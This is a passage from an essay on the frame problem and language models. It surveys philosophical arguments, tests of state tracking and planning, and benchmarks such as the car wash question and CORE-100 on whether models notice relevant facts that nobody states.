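Fodor's premise that any belief may bear on any other still holds, and the design accommodates it. Nobody limits in advance what may matter, because a token can give weight to any earlier token in the window. A computation still responds only to form, but this doesn't matter because the sentence about the ferry is now processed together with everything else in the window.

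The premise that fails is the one about heuristics. Nobody has to write a rule of relevance, because training has already shaped the scores.

Learning from data only partly answers Fodor's remaining claim, that nobody can check everything they know each time. A model can compare everything in its context window, and what it has learned affects the output without a search. But a company's records, last month's conversations and the contents of the next room are neither in the window nor part of what the model has learned, so something still has to select from them.

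### Relevance or frequent association

Philosophers were arguing about neural networks and the frame problem long before language models. Haselager and Van Rappard (1998), in *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, examined the claim that *connectionism*, which models thinking with neural networks, could easily handle a problem that classical AI could not solve. They discussed *intrinsic* representations, whose own structure carries some of the constraints of the thing they represent. In a scale model, for example, pushing a toy wagon also moves the toy bomb on top of it, so no axiom is needed to specify that the bomb moves.

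Connectionist networks spread each piece of information over many connections, which seemed a promising way to handle the frame problem. Haselager and Van Rappard doubted that such networks could encode and process large amounts of information with a complex structure, and concluded that the frame problem was no less serious for connectionism than for classical AI. Haselager (1997) had raised the same doubt in *Cognitive science and folk psychology*, though he also thought critics had been too hard on classical AI.

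In 1998 this was a fair description of small networks that worked on toy examples. The doubt was about scale, and engineers have since built far larger networks that handle long and grammatically complex text. A narrower doubt remains about whether these networks accurately track a changing situation, which is partly a question about world models.

Another worry is that a network learns only which things often occur together. "Bomb" and "explosion" often appear together in text, so a model may connect them without grasping whether this bomb matters to this plan. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, develop a version of this objection for *abduction*, reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. If you find footprints by the window, a broken lock and no laptop, you infer a burglary. If a friend then apologizes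 for borrowing the laptop, you withdraw the inference. This reasoning requires a good sense of relevance, since the footprints matter only because of what they would suggest about who was there.

Floridi and colleagues argue that language models only appear to reason in this way. The models were trained on text in which people explain things, and they produce what would probably come next in such text. A model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers. In their view, the models can propose explanations but do not test them against reality. Floridi and colleagues grant that the models often do nearly as well as people at choosing which explanation best fits a short story.

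That concession matters because the frame problem concerns whether a system finds what is relevant, whatever one calls the process. The objection also relies too heavily on the word "association", since on Chow's account of memory, the woman at the butcher's thinks of the airline by association too. It would be better to object that frequent associations may crowd out a rare but decisive fact, such as the racehorse's allergy to goldenrod.

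Models can learn more about grammar from training than which words often occur together or near each other. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. Millière and Buckner describe many experiments in which modern models' predictions follow the structure of such sentences. In one study, models trained only on text in which the subject and verb were adjacent still got the agreement right when many words separated them. In another, researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal states, and its agreement got worse, which is strong evidence that the model was using that information.

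Millière and Buckner also warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, which is to infer from a model's training on next-word prediction that prediction is all it can do. Saying that a word is the most likely continuation describes the output but does not explain how the network produced it. Memory may be enough to answer a common question, such as who first walked on the moon, but the network has to combine information it has learned to answer a question that nobody has asked before.

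But grammar is an easy case because the same patterns recur in millions of sentences. Millière and Buckner acknowledge that success on other tasks is often brittle, and that a superficial change of wording can cause models to fail. A sceptic can therefore argue that models do well on problems similar to their training examples and poorly on less similar ones. Only tests can show whether models use relevant facts that nobody points out to them.

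Floridi and colleagues accept that other systems can check explanations, but say that the need for them only proves the point. It proves the point only about the language model by itself. An agent that suspects a programming error, runs the program and reads the result has tested a hypothesis, and for practical purposes it is the agent as a whole that has to find the relevant fact.

### What reaches the window, and what happens there

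Retrieval shifts the relevance problem to the model's choice of what to search for. A program that ranks passages by their similarity to a query about steak will not return an airline's timetable. To retrieve the timetable, an earlier step must generate a query about the flight. If the program leaves out the decisive passage, nothing in the model's context window shows that it is missing.

Putting everything into a very long window may not be enough to avoid the selection, as the attention formula shows. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 2 and 100,000 others have a score of 0. The relevant token gets 7.39 / 100,007 of the total attention, or less than 0.01 per cent, whereas a score of 2 got two thirds in the earlier table. To get half, it would need a score of about 11.5, or about 13.8 with a million other tokens.

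The required score grows slowly as the window lengthens, which makes long windows more workable. A network with many heads can learn to produce a large enough lead when the match is clear, for example when the question is about a password and one sentence states it. When the connection is indirect, the right sentence may score only slightly higher than thousands of others, and its contribution can be lost among theirs. Models therefore probably use long inputs unevenly, and are better at finding a sentence that resembles the question than at noticing one whose importance depends on several other facts. Hiding a password in a long document and asking for it tests only the easier of these abilities.

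People also select more of the relevant facts for a model than they may realise. Someone who types "there is a bomb on the wagon" into a chat window has already picked out the important fact, and the model has learned from books and articles whose writers mostly mentioned things for a reason. An agent that works through log files, sensor readings or an inbox gets much less of this help.

Developers usually stop changing a model's weights when training ends. Nunes and Antunes (2024), in *Machines of Meaning*, argue that a machine that really learns what words mean would have to deal with a contemporary version of the frame problem. They require it to keep updating its model of the world as it meets new situations in which a word is relevant, using its own goals to judge relevance. A model with fixed weights doesn't do this by changing what it learned in training.

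A model with fixed weights can still take in new facts through its context window. If a family tells a household robot that the blue cup now belongs to the baby, this can affect what the robot does with the cup a minute later, and a stored note can bring the fact back the next day. But the way the model weighs such notes stays fixed. A person who has twice given the baby the wrong cup becomes more careful about cups in general, while the model has to rely on someone, or on itself, to write down the right lesson and retrieve it at the right time. How well this substitutes for learning after deployment depends in practice on the system.

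### A proof that such learning is intractable

The objections so far concern how well learning works, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* to have proved that learning cannot produce human-like intelligence in any feasible amount of time. They accept, despite Fodor's doubts, that human thinking may be computation, but they deny that engineers can feasibly recreate it. They call any systems built in the near future "at best decoys".

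Their proof concerns a problem named AI-by-Learning. An imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, can draw as many examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with what a person did in it. She has to find a program, no longer than a given limit, that produces suitable behaviour in new situations. She needs only a reasonable probability of success, and the program has to do only slightly better than chance. If 2 of 10 possible behaviours suit a situation, guessing is right 20 per cent of the time, and a program that was right 20.1 per cent of the time could pass. Because the standard is so low, a proof that nobody can meet it would be a very strong result.

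The argument goes through another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists already know to be intractable:

1. You receive examples that pair a string of zeros and ones with a single digit, 0 or 1.
2. You know that either some short, fast program predicts the digit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. You have to find out which.
3. Suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning existed. You could give it these examples and test the program it returns.
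4. If that program beats a coin toss, a perfect one exists. If it doesn't, none does.
5. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so there is no such method.

The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap at the third step. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a computer can sample from in a reasonable time, whereas Dr Ingenia's examples come from human behaviour. A method could work on human behaviour but fail on other sources. It would then not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction. The proof therefore rules out only a method that works on every source Perfect-vs-Chance allows.

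To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no network can feasibly learn to classify these photographs, which networks have done since 2012. It would also show that no network can feasibly learn to tell whether an image is darker or lighter than medium grey.

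Human behaviour has much structure that an arbitrary source lacks. Chess players make legal moves, and people rarely utter random strings of letters. Guerzhoy compares the proof to inferring that a particular case is hard because the general problem is hard. Checking whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true together is hard in general, but easy if each condition involves only two statements.

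A defender might answer that people can carry out almost any procedure, including ones whose results are practically impossible to learn from examples. For example, if someone encodes a message with a secret random key, no learner can predict the result. Guerzhoy replies that leaving the key out of the data makes the task unnatural. He also notes that people usually do long calculations on paper, and that learning would be easier if the learner could see the intermediate steps.

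A successful proof would also have to take account of *inductive bias*, a learner's built-in tendency to prefer some generalisations to others. For example, the networks that first mastered ImageNet had a design that suited photographs. A notice on the Dutch site Neerlandistiek (2024) about a talk by van Rooij states the theorem with the qualification "without additional assumptions on the class of models", and inductive bias is such an assumption. Guerzhoy concludes that it is still an open question whether human-like behaviour is learnable, and his objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands.

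The proof has the same weakness as Fodor's argument about the number of subsets. Both show that a completely general task is hopeless and wrongly assume that people face a task that general. But this reply also limits what advocates of learning can claim. If a learner succeeds only because its examples have structure that suits it, then it can judge relevance well only as long as that structure holds.

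Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, think that learning from data does not remove the problem in open-ended environments. They argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, and that these environments are *non-ergodic*. Roughly, this means that even an arbitrarily long record of the past may not show how often things happen in general. They reject the reply that a large enough neural network can approximate any function. That reply is indeed weak, because the theorems behind it show only that suitable weights exist, and training on the available data might never find them.

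Their conclusion would follow if an agent had to predict its whole environment. A driver on an unfamiliar street cannot predict what everyone will do in the next minute, but she can slow down when a ball rolls into the road, because on many other streets a ball has meant a child nearby. She lives in the same non-ergodic world as the machine and copes by using such partial regularities. A learned system can use them too, and it will have trouble, as she would, when something happens that past experience gave no reason to expect. It may have trouble more often than she does if the regularities it learned from text are not the ones that matter on the street.

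## The view that learned systems need an explicit model of the world

When a ball rolls into the road and disappears under a parked van, a driver knows that it is still there. Experience with other balls makes her expect a child to run after it, but she also has to keep track of this ball and change her mind about where it is if it rolls out on the far side. Some researchers accept that learning from data supplies more everyday knowledge than anyone could write down by hand, but cases like this lead them to think that reliable action also requires an explicit representation of the current situation, which the system updates whenever the world changes.

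Such a representation is part of a *world model*, which a system can use to predict the results of an action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of the term "surprisingly ambiguous", since people apply it to video generators, learned simulators and several other kinds of program. A world model need not cover every aspect of the environment, so one for making tea can leave out the colour of the kitchen walls.

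Supporters of this position disagree about where the model should come from. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis want to combine neural networks with stored knowledge of things such as time, space and causes, in a form that a program can reason with. Cyc was such a store, without the neural network. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wants the system to learn a predictive model instead, largely from video and other sensory data, and to try out actions in that model before taking them. It takes less work to leave the language model as it is and connect it to a conventional planner, or to a checker that rejects invalid steps. All these proposals assume that learned systems lose track of a changing situation on their own, which researchers can test.

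### Describing the world after an action

The technical frame problem arises again when a language model has to describe a room after somebody has acted in it. The model writes a new description, so it has to reproduce every unchanged fact correctly, whereas a program that stores a representation of the room in memory changes only a few entries.

*ProRAC* is a method for making language models do this more carefully. It works in three steps:

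1. The model reads the problem and extracts the initial state, the list of actions and the question.
2. For each action in turn, a separate call to the model checks whether the action is possible and then writes out the state of every object after it.
3. The model compares the question with the final state and answers it.

In the second step, the prompt also contains a description of the domain, written by a person in ordinary English. For a warehouse domain called Depots, the description lists the effects of lifting a crate off a pallet: the hoist is holding the crate, the hoist is no longer available, the pallet is clear, and so on. It therefore supplies the information that effect axioms would. Nobody writes frame axioms, because the model is supposed to have learned that lifting one crate does not move the others.

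The researchers tested ProRAC with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 on three sets of problems. The easiest, TRAC, uses a blocks world and at most five actions. GPT-4o got between 89 and 97 per cent right when asked directly, and all three models got everything right with ProRAC. ActionReasoningBench has sequences of up to 19 actions. On questions about effects in one of its domains, Mystery, ProRAC raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 52 to 100 per cent and GPT-4o's from 46 to 91. The method did not always help. In Visitall, where the problem lists every connection between locations, GPT-4o's score for tracking the whole state fell from 80 to 53 per cent, and GPT-4o-mini often did worse with the method than without it. On the third set, ACPBench, the models already did well on most of the true-or-false questions, which left less room for improvement. The researchers also found errors in ActionReasoningBench's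 reference answers and could correct only those they noticed, so small differences in its scores mean little.

They sorted the typical mistakes under the three classical problems:

- **Frame:** after an action, the model changes the state of an unrelated object, or fails to change the state of a related one.
- **Ramification:** the model updates some of the affected objects and misses others. When someone takes a block off another block and puts it on the table, the model records that the moved block is clear but not that the block underneath has become clear too.
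- **Qualification:** the model does not recognise that an action's conditions are satisfied, or adds conditions of its own and declares a possible action impossible.

The labels fit the mistakes only loosely. Only the first half of the frame category is about non-effects. The qualification problem is that nobody can list all of an action's conditions, but in these tests somebody had listed them and the model did not follow the list. Likewise, the Depots description already includes the rule that a pallet becomes clear when a hoist lifts its crate. So at least some of these mistakes are failures to apply a rule in the prompt, which is a less serious obstacle than having no rule.

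Small error rates add up over a long sequence of actions. Suppose, for illustration, that a model copies each unchanged fact correctly 99.9 per cent of the time and has to describe 50 facts after each of 19 actions. If mistakes are independent, it has about a 39 per cent chance (0.999⁹⁵⁰) of making none. With 99.99 per cent accuracy, the chance is 91 per cent. A modest improvement in a model can therefore make a large difference to whether it completes a long task.

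### Notes that go out of date

An obvious way to give a language model an explicit representation is to let it keep notes. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested how much this helps. Their agent had to move unlocked log files to an archive and never touch a locked one. It saw at the start which files were locked. After every second command, a background job toggled one file's lock and reported which file had changed, but not whether it was now locked. The lock is a fluent that a few lines of code could track perfectly by replaying the history, all of which stayed in the agent's context window.

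The agent ran on small models that can either reason in writing before each command or answer directly. Without reasoning, 22.8 per cent of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule about locks. With reasoning, the figure was between 1.4 and 2.3 per cent. It stayed that low even when the program deleted the reasoning after each turn, so keeping earlier reasoning helped little in these short episodes. In episodes twice as long, keeping it lowered the rate from 4.6 to 1.7 per cent.

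Notes could also do harm. In 75 cases, the agent's last note correctly described a file as unlocked, but a new announcement then meant it was locked. When Qwen3-8B answered directly, it moved the locked file in 10 cases with its notes removed and in 31 with them kept. When it reasoned first, it still moved the file in 21 cases. In all 21, the same file's lock had been switched before. Numbering the announcements roughly halved such mistakes.

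Mouseli and Moayedi then gave the agent an accurate table of every file's lock and location in place of its reasoning. The table did not reproduce the benefit of reasoning. This is a problem for the view that learned systems mainly lack an explicit model of the world, because the agent had one and still didn't use it reliably. McCarthy's distinction between common sense knowledge and common sense ability therefore also applies to the information in the table.

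A further test suggests that unchanged facts are not the main difficulty. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could track entities through a series of changes to their positions. The models answered more accurately than a simple program that ignored the changes, though some models failed as the number of changes grew. Adding more entities did not lower their scores, partly because the questions then more often concerned two entities that had not moved. Even so, one would expect lower scores if models had great trouble recognizing that unmoved entities stay where they were.

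### Plans checked step by step

An agent that plans has to predict states it has not yet reached. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave language models 50 tasks in plain English, such as delivering parcels by truck and aeroplane or assigning hospital patients to beds. Each task had a formal description that the models never saw. A program used it to check whether every action was possible when the agent took it and whether the plan reached the goal.

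When the models had to write out a complete plan, the best combination of model and prompt solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks, or 78 per cent. When they acted one step at a time in a simulator, where an impossible action ended the attempt, the best result was 40 per cent. The lower score cannot be due to the simulator, because an agent in it could read the whole task first, write the same plan as before and carry it out within the number of steps allowed.

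The agents could look up the current state at any time, and their instructions advised them to do so when unsure, but they checked it before only 7.3 per cent of their actions. Most failures came from attempting an action whose conditions did not hold, and checking the state first would have exposed most of these. The agents behaved like R1, which pulled out the wagon at once. Having a second copy of the model review each proposed action did not help, because it read the same history and could not look up the state.

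Ten of the tasks had no solution, for example because the only truck in the destination city was missing. The models recognised this in 32 of 360 attempts. They almost never gave up on a solvable task.

These results count against the models tested, which were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose models without special training in reasoning, because the prompting methods they wanted to examine were designed for such models. They warn that reasoning models may behave differently.

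### Whether networks form a world model by themselves

If a network develops an accurate world model during training, nobody needs to add one. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for such a model in a transformer they had trained to predict the orbits of planets. It predicted them very well, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its orbit. This should have been easy for a network that had learned Newton's law from the orbits, but the transformer's predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that described these predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the sample of data.

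A curve fitted to a planet's past positions is no longer useful once something disturbs the planet, whereas a law of force still applies. Networks trained on moves from the board game Othello showed a similar weakness. They tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next rather than the position of the pieces, but two different positions can allow the same moves now and lead to different games later.

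Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with the planets to the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the network started with no information about which places were next to each other. Liu and colleagues made three changes:

1. They gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which preserves distances.
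2. They added noise to the positions during training, so that small errors did not build up when the network predicted many steps ahead.
3. They let attention reach only the last few positions.

With the first two changes, the network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had done, and with the third it represented forces, as Newton's theory does. The third change works because in Newtonian mechanics a planet's next position depends only on its most recent positions.

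So transformers can learn such a law, and the original failure does not reveal a limit of networks in general. But Liu and colleagues knew which law they were looking for. Restricting attention to the recent past works for planets, but it would badly impair a network that had to understand a novel, where something in the first chapter may explain the last. A designer who imposes this restriction has judged what is relevant, though in a much more general way than by writing a frame axiom.

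*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently varied range of multi-step goals has learned a predictive model of its environment. The proof includes a procedure for extracting the model by giving the agent many different goals and observing what it does, much as one can infer the odds a gambler assigns to a horse from the bets he accepts. The error in the extracted model is at most of the order of 1/√n, where n measures how far ahead the goals require the agent to plan, so halving this bound requires n to be four times as large. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their environment. It also reduces the number of goals the agent must be able to achieve and improves the error to the order of (log n)/n.

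The theorem applies to agents that pursue goals, so it does not contradict the experiment with the planets, where the network only predicted positions. It supports half of the middle position, that reliable general action requires a model, because an agent without an accurate model of its environment must fail at some of the goals. But the model may be spread through the agent's weights and be evident only in the agent's behavior. The proof gives no reason to think that a designer has to build the model in or that anyone could read it.

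### The bitter lesson and the record so far

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument against building knowledge of the world into AI systems. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he wrote that AI researchers had repeatedly tried to put human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but search and learning, general methods that can use growing amounts of computing power, later worked better. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

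The argument counts mainly against stored facts and rules, and hardly at all against a world model that a network learns, since more data and computing power should improve that too. In his chess example, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied more on massive search than on human strategy, but it also kept an exact record of the board and applied exact rules to it. The example therefore suggests that programs can do without much human advice about what to do in a situation, but not that they can do without tracking the situation.

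Recent results in planning fit Sutton's pattern better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 new planning tasks, some very large, with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. In a second version of the tasks, random strings replaced all meaningful names, so a model could not rely on knowing what a truck is. The table shows how many tasks each system solved.

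| System | Meaningful names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner tested | 234 | 234 |

Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and a model cannot write such a plan without keeping fairly accurate track of the state. The language models still lagged on some kinds of task, such as those about planetary rovers, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 and the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 31. They also used far more computing power than the planners, which ran on a single processor core. Even so, newer language models could plan without help within a few years of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, whose results might have suggested otherwise.

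Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, analysed 11 models' answers to 1,040 questions about planning and found that two separate abilities explained them best. The first, judging whether an action is possible now and what state it leads to, improved with larger models and with more reasoning. The second, which barely improved, is judging everything that could happen from here on, such as which states are reachable and which facts must become true at some point in every successful plan. On the hardest type of question, about which actions can ever become possible, the models were right about 3 per cent of the time when they had to produce the answer themselves. With yes-or-no questions they scored 63 per cent, where guessing would give about 50.

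Solving the technical frame problem requires the first ability, and there is strong evidence from different models and tasks that this limit shrinks. Reasoning reduced the errors about file locks, larger models judged the next state better, and the newest models that Corrêa and colleagues tested wrote long valid plans.

It is too early to call the second a lasting limit. The largest model that Huang and colleagues tested has 27 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that larger ones may differ. The plans that Gemini 3.1 Pro found suggest that it can explore possibilities to some extent, although finding one plan that works is easier than showing that none exists. It is unclear whether the strongest models would now notice the missing truck. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite an earlier test in which o1-preview, an early reasoning model, recognised 27 per cent of unsolvable blocks-world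 tasks as unsolvable. That is better than their own models managed, but the tasks were different.

### What somebody has to list for a planner

A formal solver never loses track of a fact or draws an invalid conclusion, and a language model sometimes does both, so it seems natural to combine them. In *PrologMCP* (Mensfelt, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026), language models translated logic puzzles into Prolog and a Prolog program worked out the answers. On an ordinary sample of 400 puzzles, this was no better than using a reasoning model, as both got almost everything right. The solver helped on a harder set that used an unusual rule for the word "not". For example, if anyone who is not sad is kind, and another rule makes Anne sad, she still counts as "not sad" for the first rule because her sadness was not among the facts given at the start. The two reasoning models scored 95 and 94 per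 cent on this set, and the models with the solver scored 100 and 99.

Each of these puzzles contains every fact that matters. When a problem is harder to put into formal terms, the translation becomes the main source of error. Huang and colleagues asked a model to write a program that would list all the states reachable in a planning problem. Its accuracy on questions about reachable states fell from 57 to 35 per cent, mostly because it described the problem incorrectly and the program explored the wrong set of states. Across all question types, the program's list was correct in 325 cases, and the final answer was correct in every one of them.

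The difficulty starts before translation, because somebody has to decide which fluents, actions and goals to include in the description of a kitchen. *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (Bachner and Gamliel, 2025), a student project, gives two small examples. In one, a robot has to heat soup, but Bachner and Gamliel deliberately left out the action of starting the microwave. The planner reported that it could find no plan, which was correct given the description but no help in getting the soup heated. In the other, the robot has to fetch a beer from the fridge, open it and put it on the table. The planner's solution leaves the fridge door open, because the goal covers only the beer and closing the door would make the plan longer.

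A planner depends on a list that somebody has written, as Reiter's successor state axioms do, and its plan is valid only for the goal it was given. Somebody can add the goal that the fridge should be closed, but they must also think of the tap and the cat asleep in the laundry basket. A faster planner does not help with any of these, so this limit on planners is lasting.

Bachner and Gamliel used a language model to fill the gaps. It identified the missing action for the microwave and added a step that closed the fridge, though nobody had specifically asked for either. Two examples chosen by the students cannot establish how often this would work, but they show that in such a system the planner guarantees that the plan fits the description, while the language model has to identify what the description leaves out.

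## Do current models use relevant facts that nobody states?

If a planner relies on a language model to notice what a description leaves out, the quality of the plan depends on what the model notices. Written tests provide partial evidence of how well models do this. The strongest models tested in mid-2026 usually took an unstated fact into account when it mattered, while weaker ones often missed it. In the most careful of these studies, all ten models also acted on such facts when they didn't matter, and did so more often than people. Most tests cannot detect that mistake.

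### The Winograd schemas

For years the best-known test of this kind was a set of sentence pairs called Winograd schemas, which Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed in 2012 and named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", for example, the program has to work out what "it" refers to. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, although the grammar stays the same. The sentence doesn't include the fact that a thing has to be smaller than its container.

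Because of the pairing, a program that always picks the first noun gets only half the sentences right. By 2019, however, language models with extra training on similar problems got more than 90 per cent right. In a later review, a group that included Davis and Morgenstern accepted that programs had beaten the test, but doubted that the programs had acquired common sense.

One reason for doubt is that the wording of some sentences reveals the answer. If a tree has crashed through the roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired, a program can choose the roof without working out what happened, because people write about repairing roofs and hardly ever about repairing trees. The sentences had also been on the web for years, so later models could have learned them.

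### The car wash question

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four AI assistants that he wanted to wash his car and asked, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that the post drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News, where people connected it with the frame problem. The connection is fair, because the answer depends on a commonly known fact that the model has to supply unprompted, while the short distance suggests walking.

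Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first try, 42 chose "walk". Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times:

| Correct answers out of 10 | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
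| 0 | 33 |

Together, the models were right in 106 of 530 attempts, or 20 per cent. The five that were always right were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

Opper also had another company put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5 per cent of them chose "drive". Wunderlich writes that this beats 48 of the 53 models, but seven models did better in his own results, which leaves 46. He says he had expected people to do much better. They had two buttons and no reason to think hard, so some may have pressed one at random. But that could explain the whole shortfall only if 57 per cent of them did it, so quite a few people probably thought of the distance and forgot the car.

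Opper has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells tools for giving models better context, which the article recommends as a remedy. But it publishes the data from every run, and later studies found the same weakness.

Wunderlich left all models on their default settings, so he did not directly test whether more reasoning helps. His results for related models suggest it sometimes helps. Grok 4.1 was right eight times with reasoning and never without it. The reasoning version of Kimi K2 was right twice, and the ordinary version was never right. However, Sonar Reasoning Pro was also never right.

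Instructions can help a lot, but the benefit can be lost when other instructions are added. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a version of the question with the car wash 100 metres away. When the only other text was a structured reasoning prompt called STAR, the model recommended driving in all 100 trials. When the same prompt was part of a longer set of instructions, like those companies write for their products, the model recommended driving in 0 of 20 trials with one set and 6 of 20 with another.

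A model can also give the correct answer for reasons unrelated to the car. Perplexity's Sonar Pro sometimes recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was right ten times out of ten, although most of the larger Gemini models failed. It may have taken the car into account or may just be biased towards driving, and the test cannot show which.

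### Taking the hidden fact away

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether a model used the hidden fact by asking a second question in which that fact no longer matters. For example, somebody who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash doesn't need to bring the car. A model that took the car into account will now recommend walking, while one that simply favours driving will still recommend driving. The earlier Winograd schemas used the same kind of control.

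Li and colleagues first examined seven models whose weights anyone can download. They measured how strongly each model favoured "walk" over "drive" for trips to a car wash and to a coffee shop, at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, the distance to the car wash would make no difference. In all seven models, the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both destinations, though it was weaker overall for the car wash. Qwen3-32B, for example, switched to driving at 2 kilometres for the car wash and 5 kilometres for the coffee shop.

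GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at every distance, as it should, but it hardly favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. The need for the car shifted its preference about as much as in some of the models that failed. The seven models had to answer immediately, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have answered after reasoning in writing.

Li and colleagues wrote CORE-100, a broader test made up of 100 pairs of everyday questions. In each pair, a small edit makes the hidden fact irrelevant. One edit, for example, replaces a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry. Five people judged every version, and the test kept a pair only if at least four of them agreed on the answer to each version. In July 2026, ten models answered every question seven times. The table shows how often some of the models chose the action that the hidden fact would require, such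 as driving.

| | Hidden fact applies | Hidden fact does not apply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 82.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 61.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 41.0 |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 86.7 |

A perfect score would be 100 per cent in the first column and 0 in the second, a difference of 100. A model that always recommended driving would also get 100 in the first column, but its difference would be 0. Most tests measure only what the first column shows, and there Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first of the ten models. It falls to fourth when the models are ranked by the difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the human raters, and the other nine models did worse. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because questions were kept or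 dropped based on the raters' own agreement.

The models that overlooked facts mostly did so on questions of the car wash type, where something has to be present at the destination. GPT-5.4 got 47 per cent of these right, but made no mistakes on the other types when the hidden fact applied. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of them right. The test contains only 16 such questions, but an earlier set of 500 prompts by the same researchers showed a similar pattern, with an average of 61.5 per cent for this type and between 82 and 93 per cent for the others.

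Li and colleagues also added a clause stating the missing fact, for instance that the couch is far too heavy to carry. Every model then chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time, and the weakest ones improved most. So the models can use the fact once somebody has selected it for them. McCarthy's egg example illustrates the same difference between having knowledge and applying it.

General advice helped much less than stating the fact. The researchers told four models to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and advice produced a statistically reliable improvement, of 4 points. Listing conditions made GPT-5.4 about 5 points more likely to act on a fact that didn't apply. The STAR prompt may have a similar side effect, so its perfect score may be less impressive than it looks. With that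 prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned in every trial that the car had to be there, but nobody checked whether it would also have recommended driving to buy a gift card.

### Details that mislead

An irrelevant detail has little effect on accuracy if it suggests no particular answer. Li and colleagues added irrelevant clauses, such as one about the colour of the couch's fabric, and the models' accuracy changed by at most 2.3 points. A detail that suggests the wrong answer has a larger effect. For 19 situations in their larger set, they wrote three versions with a strong, a medium and a weak misleading cue. In one situation, a car wash was 50 metres from the front door, a ten-minute walk away, or two miles away. The average accuracy of 14 models was 70 per cent with the strong cue, 76 with the medium one and 84 with the weak one, although the hidden fact was the same in all three versions.

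This fits the worry that a network may overlook a decisive fact because other associations are more frequent. "Nearby" often appears with "walk" in text, while the colour of a couch isn't associated with any particular way of moving it.

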